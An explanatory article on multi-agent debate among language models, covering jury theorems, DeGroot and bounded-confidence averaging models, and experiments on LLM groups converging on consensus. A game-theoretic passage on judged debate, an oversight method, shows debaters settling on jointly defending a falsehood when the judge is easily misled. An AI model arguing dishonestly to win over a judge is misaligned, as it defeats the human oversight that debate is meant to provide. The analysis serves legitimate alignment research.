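# Does multi-agent debate converge on truth? Dynamical and game-theoretic models

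## What debate is and what converging on truth means

In artificial intelligence research, debate is a procedure in which two or more AI systems, usually large language models, exchange arguments about a question before they or a judge settles on an answer. Some researchers use debate to get better answers than a single model gives. Others use it to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes these two purposes, each of which has its own procedure and mathematics.

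### Two forms of debate

In peer discussion, several agents, each a running copy of a language model, answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds, without a judge. Du and colleagues set out a widely copied protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), mainly using three agents and two rounds. In one of their examples, two agents work on a school problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595 gems. The agents first answered 225 and 595. After reading each other's working, they answered 560 and 595, and a round later both answered 595.

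In judged debate, debaters argue for competing answers, and a judge, human or model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, each aiming to maximise its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge can decide by following the one line of argument the debaters chose, without surveying everything that matters about both places.

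The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical. They tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, received only six pixels that the programs chose to reveal. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it had to name in advance. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but after a debate it chose the honest program's digit on 88.9% of the images. The experimenters assigned the honest role, and the programs chose their moves by searching ahead against the judge itself. The 88.9% figure therefore measures how far good play favours honesty, not whether training would produce an honest debater. Results with human judges are mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with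 Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites one study in which debate did not make judges more accurate and a later one in which it did.

### Three questions about convergence

Whether debate converges on truth is really three questions. Does the debate settle, so that further rounds change nothing? Which answers does it settle on? Are those answers true?

A small invented example shows how they differ. Three agents work on the treasure chest problem; one answers 595 and the other two answer 560. The table tracks their answers under three rules: every agent adopts the majority answer, every agent keeps its own, or every agent copies the next one in a ring.

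| Round | Adopt the majority | Keep own answer | Copy the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 595, 560, 560 | 595, 560, 560 | 595, 560, 560 |
| 1 | 560, 560, 560 | 595, 560, 560 | 560, 560, 595 |
| 2 | 560, 560, 560 | 595, 560, 560 | 560, 595, 560 |
| 3 | 560, 560, 560 | 595, 560, 560 | 595, 560, 560 |

Agents who adopt the majority answer reach consensus, meaning they all hold the same opinion, but that opinion is false. Agents who keep their own answers settle immediately without agreeing, although one of them is right throughout. In the ring, the true answer passes from agent to agent forever, and the group neither settles nor agrees.

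Language models often behave somewhat like the first group. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among three small open-weight models and compared each with a control in which the same agents reconsidered the question for as many rounds without seeing one another's answers. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94–99% were unanimous by round twelve, against about 36% in the control. In shorter runs of three rounds, groups that began two against one and became unanimous ended on the initial majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. Discussion also raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control. But the majority does not always win. Du and colleagues show one debate in which a lone correct agent persuades the others, and another in which the agents agree on 38 even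 though the correct answer, 40, had been given earlier. They warn that convergence is not guaranteed and that the final answer need not be correct.

Disagreement can persist too. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion, and members' last choices matched their first in 92–97% of comparisons. The opinion questions have no correct answer, so only the first two questions about convergence apply to them. The third needs a standard outside the discussion. The facts that make an answer correct must not depend on how the group deliberates or votes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

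### Peer discussion as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and an update rule that turns the present state into the next one. For peer discussion, the state is the list of the agents' opinions in round $t$, written $x_t$, and the update rule $F$ gives their opinions a round later:

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t).$$

A fixed point is a set of opinions that the rule leaves unchanged, $F(x^*) = x^*$. It is stable if nearby opinions return to it. A cycle is a sequence of states that repeats, like the three-round one in the last column of the table.

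Under the majority rule, unanimity on 560 is a stable fixed point, because if one agent is switched to another answer, the next round switches it back. Unanimity on 595 is just as stable. $F$ does not depend on the contents of the chest, so the starting answers alone determine which of the two the group reaches. In the ring, unanimity is still a fixed point but not a stable one, because a single dissenting answer would circulate indefinitely.

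The opinions in $x_t$ may be chosen options, probabilities, or vectors that encode the meaning of a message. *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2026) uses vectors. In its model, agents give more weight to messages that resemble their own beliefs, and a single number measures how far the group is from a common answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so $F$ generally determines only the probabilities of the next state. In a very large group, the randomness averages out. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses this to model a debate as a deterministic map from the group's leaning in one round to its leaning in the next.

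This view of discussion came after the protocols. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that the early debate papers reported gains in accuracy without modelling how beliefs change from round to round. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) write the process as one update applied $T$ times, followed by a vote. Setting $T = 0$ leaves only the vote, which makes voting and discussion easy to compare.

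### Judged debate as a game

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs that depend on what all of them choose. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

Here is a judged debate cut down to its opening move. Each debater argues either for the true answer or for one particular false answer. If they choose differently, the judge sides with the truth with probability $q$; if they choose alike, a coin toss decides. A win pays $+1$ and a loss $-1$, so an honest debater facing a dishonest one expects $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$. With $q = 0.8$, the first debater's expected payoffs are:

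| | Second argues for the truth | Second argues for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| First argues for the truth | 0 | +0.6 |
| First argues for the falsehood | −0.6 | 0 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy here, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. Two honest debaters are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If the judge is easier to mislead, with $q = 0.4$, the $+0.6$ becomes $-0.2$ and the $-0.6$ becomes $+0.2$, so falsehood is dominant. At the new equilibrium both debaters defend the same false answer, so neither exposes it.

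Many games have no dominant strategy. For example, a judge might always prefer Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii. Every answer loses to one of the others, so in the only Nash equilibrium, both debaters pick one of the three at random with equal probability. The order of play therefore matters. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other responds. With this judge, a debater who must commit to a single destination first always loses, but it could break even if both debaters chose simultaneously.

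In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) fully formalize judged debate as a two-player zero-sum game. All Nash equilibria of such a game yield the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. But payoffs depend on the judge's verdict, which can be wrong, so they separately define the debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one. In their strict sense, a debate promotes truth only if every equilibrium, in every possible state of the world, leads to zero error.

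Dynamical models suit peer discussion because its rules include no payoff. The agents are already trained when the discussion starts, so experimenters can measure how they respond to one another's text, and modellers can work out where repeated responses lead. In judged debate, training keeps changing the debaters in whatever direction wins, so their present habits are a poor guide to their later ones. Modellers instead look for strategies at which the debaters have no incentive to change. The division is not strict, since training is itself a step-by-step process that may cycle without reaching an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would be stable near an honest equilibrium, but that hope depends on their central claim.

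### The baseline: majority vote

Any discussion has to be compared with what the same agents achieve in silence. The usual yardstick is majority vote, which takes the most common of their independent first answers. Its mathematics goes back to the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that a group chooses between two options, one of them correct, that each voter is right with the same probability $p$ above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. For $n$ voters it is

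$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

where each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right.

If five voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. This is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes (0.346, 0.259 and 0.078). With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The expected number of correct votes is then 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a result at least two standard deviations below the mean. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. It is right about 32% of the time with five voters and 2% with 101.

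Questions put to language models often have more than two options, so Choi and colleagues prove a version for $K$ options. The correct answer need only be the most likely one, even if its probability is well below one half. The result depends on $\Delta$, the gap in probability between the correct answer and the runner-up. Once the number of agents exceeds $K/\Delta^2$, the guaranteed minimum accuracy of the vote rises towards 1 as more agents are added. If each agent picks the correct answer with probability 40% and each of three wrong answers with probability 20%, that threshold is 100 agents, and with 1,600 agents the guaranteed accuracy exceeds 99.9%. Small groups usually do better than this minimum.

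All of this depends on the votes being independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never meet still err together if they share evidence, concepts or methods. Suppose the evidence misleads everyone on a tenth of all questions, so that each voter is right 15% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the rest. Each voter is still right 60% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 voters is now right on about 90% of questions instead of 98%, and adding more voters would not improve the results on the misleading tenth.

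Language models have a great deal in common, and the cost is measurable. If the errors of $n$ voters have an average pairwise correlation $\varphi$, the group carries roughly the weight of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varphi}$$

independent voters. However large the group, this never exceeds $1/\varphi$; at a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) notes, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent voters. The majority was right 72% of the time, where independent voting would have given about 94%, and the best single model did almost as well as the panel. Human annotators disagree about many of these items too, so some of the shared errors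 may be defensible readings.

The pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting can still help when errors are correlated. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a vote of three classifiers built on one model but given different inputs outperformed each one alone, because about a quarter of each classifier's errors were ones the other two didn't make.

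The accuracy of a vote depends on how accurate and how independent the agents are, and discussion changes both. Agents who share what they know may each become more accurate, but they also become more alike. After twelve rounds, the three agents of Batra and colleagues were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the gains credited to discussion to the vote. By the jury theorem, five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote about 68% of the time. If they talk until they always agree, their vote is only as accurate as one agent's answer, so discussion must raise that agent's accuracy above 68% to do better than a vote without discussion. With 101 such agents, it must raise it above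 98%.

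## Averaging models of opinion

In the oldest mathematical models of discussion, agents change their opinions gradually instead of discarding all but the majority's answer at once. Opinions are numbers, such as estimates of a quantity or probabilities that a claim is true, and in each round every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it has read. John French published a model of this kind in 1956 to describe social influence. Morris DeGroot independently proposed a general version in 1974 as a way for experts to reach agreement (Proskurnikov, Calafiore and Cao, 2019, *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling*).

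### The DeGroot model

Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s opinion. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1. The update rule is

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad\text{or}\qquad x(t+1) = W x(t).$$

After $t$ rounds the opinions are $W^t x(0)$, so the long-run outcome depends on what happens to high powers of the matrix $W$.

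Suppose that agents A, B and C each estimate the probability that some claim is true. A averages the opinions of B and C, B copies A, and C copies B:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights come from an example in Golub and Jackson (2010), *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. If the initial opinions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the discussion runs as follows.

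| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 0.675 | 0.656 | 0.638 |
| Limit | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

The agents agree on 0.66, although the plain average of their first opinions is 0.6. The difference comes from their unequal influence. Write $s_i$ for the share of the final consensus that comes from agent $i$'s first opinion. An agent's influence is the sum of the influences of those who heed it, each multiplied by the weight they give it:

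$$s_j = \sum_i s_i w_{ij}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad sW = s.$$

The vector $s$ is the left eigenvector of $W$ for the eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. Here A receives all of B's weight and nothing else, so $s_A = s_B$. C receives half of A's weight and nothing else, so $s_C = \tfrac12 s_A$. The influences are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average of the opinions weighted by these influences never changes, because $s\,x(t+1) = sWx(t) = s\,x(t)$. In round 1, for example, it is $0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.66$. If the opinions all approach a single number, that number must be 0.66.

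Whether the agents reach consensus depends on the network. A network is strongly connected if every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries. It is aperiodic if the lengths of its loops have no common divisor greater than 1. In this network, A and B form a loop of two steps and all three agents form a loop of three, so it is both strongly connected and aperiodic. A strongly connected group reaches consensus from every starting point exactly when its network is aperiodic. Otherwise, opinions can cycle forever, as in a ring where each agent copies the next.

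According to Proskurnikov and colleagues, a network reaches consensus if and only if it contains a single group that no outsider influences and whose opinions reach everyone else, and this group is aperiodic. The consensus depends only on that group. In French's example, one person sees nobody else's opinion, a second averages the first person's opinion with their own, and a third averages all three. Everyone ends up with the first person's initial opinion. If there are two closed groups, neither influences the other, and they generally settle on different values.

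The speed of convergence depends on $|\lambda_2|$, the absolute value of the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ by absolute value. In the long run, disagreement is multiplied by about $|\lambda_2|$ each round. For A, B and C, $|\lambda_2|$ is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, so disagreement halves about every two rounds. If each agent instead kept 95% of the weight on its own opinion and spread the rest equally over the whole group, $|\lambda_2|$ would be 0.95 and halving would take 13 or 14 rounds. Convergence is also slow in groups divided into factions whose members listen mostly to each other, because little influence crosses between factions.

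### When averaging finds the truth

So far nothing in the model refers to truth. Golub and Jackson add it through the first opinions. There is a true value $\mu$, and agent $i$ starts with $x_i(0) = \mu + e_i$, where the errors $e_i$ are independent and average out to zero. No agent is almost perfectly informed at the start. The consensus is then $\mu + \sum_i s_i e_i$, and if every error has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the consensus is

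$$\sigma^2 \sum_i s_i^2.$$

Let $s_{\max}$ be the largest influence in the group. Since the influences add up to 1, $\sum_i s_i^2$ lies between $s_{\max}^2$ and $s_{\max}$. The error of the consensus therefore goes to zero as the group grows if and only if the largest influence goes to zero. Golub and Jackson prove this for any sequence of networks in which opinions converge, without assuming equal variances.

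The reciprocal of the sum, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, is the number of independent opinions whose equal-weight average would be as accurate as the consensus. It is about 2.8 for A, B and C, and $n$ for $n$ equally influential agents.

One overweighted agent is enough to break the condition. Suppose that each of many followers gives a leader a weight $u$ and keeps the rest for itself, while the leader gives a total weight $v$ to the followers, spread equally, and keeps the rest. In the eigenvector equation, the influence flowing to the leader must equal the influence flowing back, so $(1 - s_L)\,u = s_L v$ and

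$$s_L = \frac{u}{u+v}.$$

The leader's influence depends on how much weight it receives relative to how much it gives, not on the number of followers. If $u = v = 0.2$, the leader supplies half of the consensus, whether it has ten followers or ten million. With a thousand followers, $\sum_i s_i^2$ is 0.25025, so the 1,001 agents are worth about four equally weighted ones. Reducing both weights to 0.01 slows the discussion but leaves the leader with half the influence.

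An agent can also dominate without a large audience. For example, agents in a long line might each give 80% of their weight to their left-hand neighbour and 20% to their right-hand one, with the agent at the left end giving the 80% to itself. Only one other agent listens directly to the agent at the left end, but the end agent holds about three quarters of all influence because opinions flow mainly from left to right. Golub and Jackson show that two conditions on the network together prevent such dominance. No small group may receive disproportionately more weight than it gives out, and small groups may not confine their attention to a narrow part of society.

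Fast agreement is not evidence of accuracy. If all agents give their whole weight to the same agent, they adopt that agent's opinion after one round, including any error in it. If each agent instead keeps most of the weight on its own opinion and spreads the rest evenly among the others, the group converges slowly on the average of the initial opinions.

In the same formula, $\sum_i s_i^2$ is smallest when all influences equal $1/n$. The consensus is then the plain average of the first opinions, which anyone could have computed without a discussion. So when agents are equally accurate and their errors are independent, rounds of averaging can at best match that average. Unequal influence helps only if more accurate agents have more of it. Averaging can still beat a majority vote because it takes confidence into account, but this gain doesn't require discussion either. For example, if three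 agents give a true claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the majority rejects it, while the average of 0.57 favours it.

As with majority vote, independence is the demanding assumption. If the first errors have a pairwise correlation $\varphi$, the variance of the consensus becomes

$$\sigma^2\Big[\varphi + (1-\varphi)\sum_i s_i^2\Big],$$

so the group is again worth fewer than $1/\varphi$ independent agents, however its influence is divided. A bias common to all the agents is worse, since averaging leaves it in place in full.

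The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, an assumption that *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops. The weight of each initial opinion then depends on how many agents without an opinion it reaches first, so a few well-placed agents can supply the opinions of many others. Networks that would use all the available information in the original model may use only a fraction of it.

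### Agents who hold on to their first opinion

In a connected, aperiodic DeGroot group, disagreement always disappears, which makes the model a poor description of many real discussions. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed one thing: each agent keeps returning to its first opinion. That opinion is an anchor, meaning it goes on pulling the agent back whatever its neighbours say. If $g_i$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull on agent $i$, the rule is

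$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\,x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

With $g_i = 0$ for everyone this is the DeGroot model. With $g_i = 1$ the agent never moves.

To find where opinions settle, put the $g_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $G$ and let $M = (I-G)W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rule becomes $x(t+1) = Gx(0) + Mx(t)$. Applying it repeatedly gives

$$x(t) = \left(I + M + M^2 + \dots + M^{t-1}\right)G\,x(0) + M^t x(0).$$

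If the network is strongly connected and at least one agent has a positive $g_i$, some weight leaks out of $M$ whenever influence passes through that agent. The powers $M^t$ therefore shrink to zero, the bracket becomes a geometric series, and the opinions approach

$$x^* = (I - M)^{-1} G\,x(0).$$

This limit is rarely a consensus. Suppose all agents end up at the same value $z$. Substituting it into the rule gives $z = g_i x_i(0) + (1-g_i)z$, which simplifies to $g_i\,(x_i(0) - z) = 0$. So every anchored agent, meaning one with a positive $g_i$, must have started at $z$, and the group cannot reach consensus if any two anchored agents start with different opinions.

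If A, B and C each have $g_i = 0.5$, their opinions approach 0.74, 0.67 and 0.48. Discussion narrows the gap between the highest and lowest from 0.6 to 0.25, and further rounds cannot close it. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) reproduces an example by Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third is not influenced by the others. They settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. If they were not anchored to their starting opinions, the same weights would bring everyone to 75.

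If only one agent is anchored, the condition for consensus holds automatically, with $z$ equal to that agent's first opinion. For example, if A alone has a positive $g_i$, even 0.01, all three agents end at 0.9, and the initial opinions of B and C have no effect on the outcome. A less stubborn A would take longer to bring the others to 0.9, but the final result would be the same. The effect on accuracy is the same as that of an overweighted leader who has all of the influence.

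Disagreement can also persist without anchors if the weight agents give one another shrinks quickly enough. Hegselmann and Krause consider two agents, one of whom never changes its opinion. From round 2 onwards, the other gives the first a weight of $1/t$ in round $t$. The fraction of the original gap remaining is $(1-\tfrac12)(1-\tfrac13)(1-\tfrac14)\cdots$, which falls to zero, so they still reach consensus. If the weight is $1/t^2$, the product approaches one half, and the second agent ends up only halfway to the first.

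### Agents who ignore distant opinions

In the bounded-confidence model, which Ulrich Krause formulated in 1997 and explored with Rainer Hegselmann, agents heed only opinions close to their own. If $N_i(t)$ is the set of agents whose opinions lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of agent $i$'s, including agent $i$ itself, then

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t).$$

The weights now depend on the opinions, so no single matrix $W$ describes the whole discussion. Two agents are linked only while their opinions are close enough, and averaging can break the link by moving their opinions too far apart.

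*On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (Kurz and Rambau, 2014) gives an example with twelve agents. They start at positions spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 0.8, with two agents at each of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and one at each of the other positions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every agent is within reach of its neighbours, so a chain of links joins the whole group.

| Agents | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
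|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.8 | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

Agent 4 starts with a neighbour on each side and doesn't move, because their pulls cancel out. Agent 3 moves towards the pair at the bottom and agent 5 towards the pair in the middle, so after one round both are more than 0.1 from agent 4, which is left alone. The group ends in five clusters that no longer affect one another.

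Hegselmann and Krause show that opinions in such a group always stop changing after finitely many rounds, either in consensus or in separate clusters. They ran simulations with 625 agents whose first opinions were random numbers between 0 and 1. In single runs from the same starting opinions, 38 distinct opinions survived with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, two with $\varepsilon = 0.15$, and one with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. When agents took account of opinions further above their own than below, the final opinions shifted upwards. The number and position of the clusters thus depend on the agents' tolerance and starting opinions, not on which opinion is correct.

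### No opinion leaves the starting range

The three models differ on whether a group reaches consensus, but in all three, every agent's opinion stays between the group's lowest and highest initial opinions in every round. This limit matters more for truth than the difference over consensus does.

The proof goes round by round. The claim is true at the start. Suppose that it is true in round $t$. In the DeGroot and bounded-confidence models, an agent's next opinion is an average of current opinions with non-negative weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, so

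$$m = \sum_j w_j\,m \;\le\; \sum_j w_j\,x_j(t) \;\le\; \sum_j w_j\,H = H.$$

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the average also includes the agent's first opinion, which lies between $m$ and $H$ too, and the weights still add up to $g_i + (1-g_i) = 1$. The claim therefore holds in round $t+1$ and, by induction, in every later round. The weights need not stay fixed, so the claim holds even if agents change whom they trust every round, for any reason.

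If three agents give a true claim probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, averaging can't take any of them above 0.4, whatever the network, order of speaking or number of rounds. A group that accepts only claims above 0.5 will therefore never accept this one. Golub and Jackson's theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that the initial opinions are scattered around the truth.

When there are several possible answers, an opinion is a list of probabilities and the bound applies to each entry. Suppose one agent gives answers X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Averaging can shift their support between X and Y, but both agents will give Z a probability of 0.1 in every round. If Z is correct, averaging cannot lead them to it. The restriction is tighter than a separate range for each entry, because the whole list must stay in the convex hull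 of the initial lists, the set of all their weighted averages. For these two agents, the hull is the line segment between their initial opinions.

A true opinion at the edge of the range is almost as hard to reach. In the treasure chest problem, one agent answers 595 and two answer 560. If they averaged these numbers with equal weights, they would agree on about 572, which none of them had calculated. They could agree on the correct answer, 595, only if the agent who started there had all the influence.

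### A pull towards the truth

To get outside the range, an agent needs something besides other agents' opinions. In *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (2006), Hegselmann and Krause supply it by adding the truth itself to the bounded-confidence model:

$$x_i(t+1) = \alpha_i\,\mu + (1-\alpha_i)\,\frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t).$$

Agents with a positive $\alpha_i$ are truth seekers. The rest respond only to other agents, as before. Mathematically, the truth acts like an extra agent whose opinion is fixed at $\mu$ and to which truth seekers always give weight, so the range of possible opinions widens to include $\mu$.

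If every agent is a truth seeker, the whole group converges on the truth, however small the $\alpha_i$ are and wherever the agents start. Hegselmann and Krause conjectured from simulations that the truth seekers still all converge on the truth when other agents are present, and Kurz and Rambau proved it. The other agents may or may not converge on it. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.05$, with one truth seeker at 0 and five other agents at 0.1. If the truth seeker's $\alpha$ is $2/3$, the others move to 0.083 in the first round, and from then on their distance from the truth shrinks by a ninth per round, so all six agents converge on the truth. If more non-truth-seekers started at 0.3, they would stay there, since nobody would come within 0.1 of them.

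A truth seeker can get very close to the truth and then be pulled away. In one example, the truth is 0.1, a truth seeker with $\alpha = 0.1$ starts at 0.2, and an ordinary agent starts at 0.001, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For 44 rounds only the truth and its own opinion influence the truth seeker, and it comes within 0.001 of the truth. The other agent is then just within reach, and in the next round the truth seeker drops to 0.056, though it eventually recovers. Starting the other agent closer to zero can delay this drop by any number of rounds, so no limit on the convergence time can depend only on the number of agents, $\varepsilon$ and the weights. *The Total s-Energy of a Multiagent System* (2010) obtains a limit by restricting how many digits the starting opinions may have, but this limit grows faster than exponentially with the number of agents. It also extends the convergence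 result for truth seekers to opinions with several coordinates.

These theorems assume that agents have access to the truth. An agent that can recheck a calculation or look up a fact might have something like a positive $\alpha_i$, but the model does not explain where the pull comes from. The proofs also do not require $\mu$ to be true, and the same agents would converge just as reliably on any other fixed number in its place. Language models may well acquire such a pull in training. *Hidden Anchors* describes discussions in which the probability of the correct answer rose above every agent's starting value, which none of the three averaging models allows. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant pull towards an opinion that depends on the language model and the topic, and that may be false.

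## Testing averaging models on language models

Averaging models predict that disagreement will shrink at a rate set by the network, that the group will settle on a weighted average of its initial opinions, and that no opinion will leave the range of those initial opinions. In experiments with language models, the first prediction has held up much better than the other two.

### The right speed and the wrong destination

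In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran 764 discussions on eight subjects, including bitcoin, veganism and remote work. In each, 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash exchanged written statements with their neighbours for 80 rounds, usually on a random network. The prompts gave each agent an initial stance (for, neutral or against) and, in most runs, told it how much weight to put on its own previous opinion, typically 60% or 80%, with the rest split equally among its neighbours. A second model, GPT-5 nano, scored every statement from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

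The agents usually came close to agreement. In 50 discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 along a nearly exponential curve. The speed also matched DeGroot's model, which predicts from the second eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ of the weight matrix that disagreement halves every

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, which is about 3.1 rounds for $|\lambda_2| = 0.8$ and 6.6 for $|\lambda_2| = 0.9$. The halving times in 110 discussions followed this curve closely.

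The model's forecast of where the group would settle was almost useless. Its typical error was 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1, and when the researchers sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, it was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The subject affected the outcome far more than the group's initial opinions did. Groups that began with a large majority in favour of bitcoin could still end up against it, while discussions of veganism leaned towards approval.

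Yazici and colleagues attribute the destination to biases that the model acquired in training. A small addition to the averaging rule shows how such a bias could change the destination and leave the speed nearly intact. Suppose that every agent gives a weight $\beta$ to the same built-in opinion $b$:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\beta)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \beta b.$$

The pull toward $b$ is the same for every agent, so it cancels out of the difference between any two agents, and disagreement is multiplied by about $(1-\beta)|\lambda_2|$ each round. The influence-weighted average, which stays constant under plain averaging, moves a fraction $\beta$ of the remaining distance to $b$ each round. With $\beta = 0.03$ and $|\lambda_2| = 0.8$, disagreement halves every 2.7 rounds, compared with 3.1 under plain averaging, and this difference would be hard to see in noisy data. But after 80 rounds, only 9% of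 the average's initial distance from $b$ remains.

The match on speed partly reflects how well Gemini follows instructions, because the prompts told the agents what weights to use. When the researchers left the numerical self-weights out of the prompts, the average final disagreement rose from 0.083 to 0.165.

### Does the network matter?

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on speed. It first measures the update rule directly in single exchanges, using eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each test gave a model a claim, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, and a probability that the model had supposedly already assigned to it. The model then read another participant's probability and gave an updated one. Dhayalkar computed this updated probability from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible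 two-digit number, which avoids sampling noise. The 73,080 measurements covered 45 claims and four wordings of the other participant's message.

If an agent moves from $x$ to $x'$ after reading $y$, the weight it gave to the other opinion is

$$\frac{x' - x}{y - x}.$$

Averaging requires the weight an agent gives to the other opinion to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that starts at 0.50, reads 0.80 and answers 0.44 has moved away from the other opinion, so its weight is −0.2. Depending on the model, 5–24% of updates had negative weights, and 22–68% fell outside the range between the two opinions. The second figure needs correcting because models also change their answers when simply asked to reconsider. Counting only the updates that went in the opposite direction to the change a model makes on its own, 4–38% fell outside the range.

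To study large groups, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a function and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on 27 networks. The network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the group's final average opinion. Results were similar for groups of 12 actual models run for eight rounds. On false claims, changing the network shifted the final average by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82.

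The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Yazici and colleagues found that the network governs how fast agents agree, while Dhayalkar tested whether it governs their final opinions. Neither study found that the initial opinions and the network determine the final opinions, as DeGroot's model predicts. The title *Network Topology Does Not Matter* is therefore broader than the experiments support, since a designer can still use a better-connected network to get quicker agreement.

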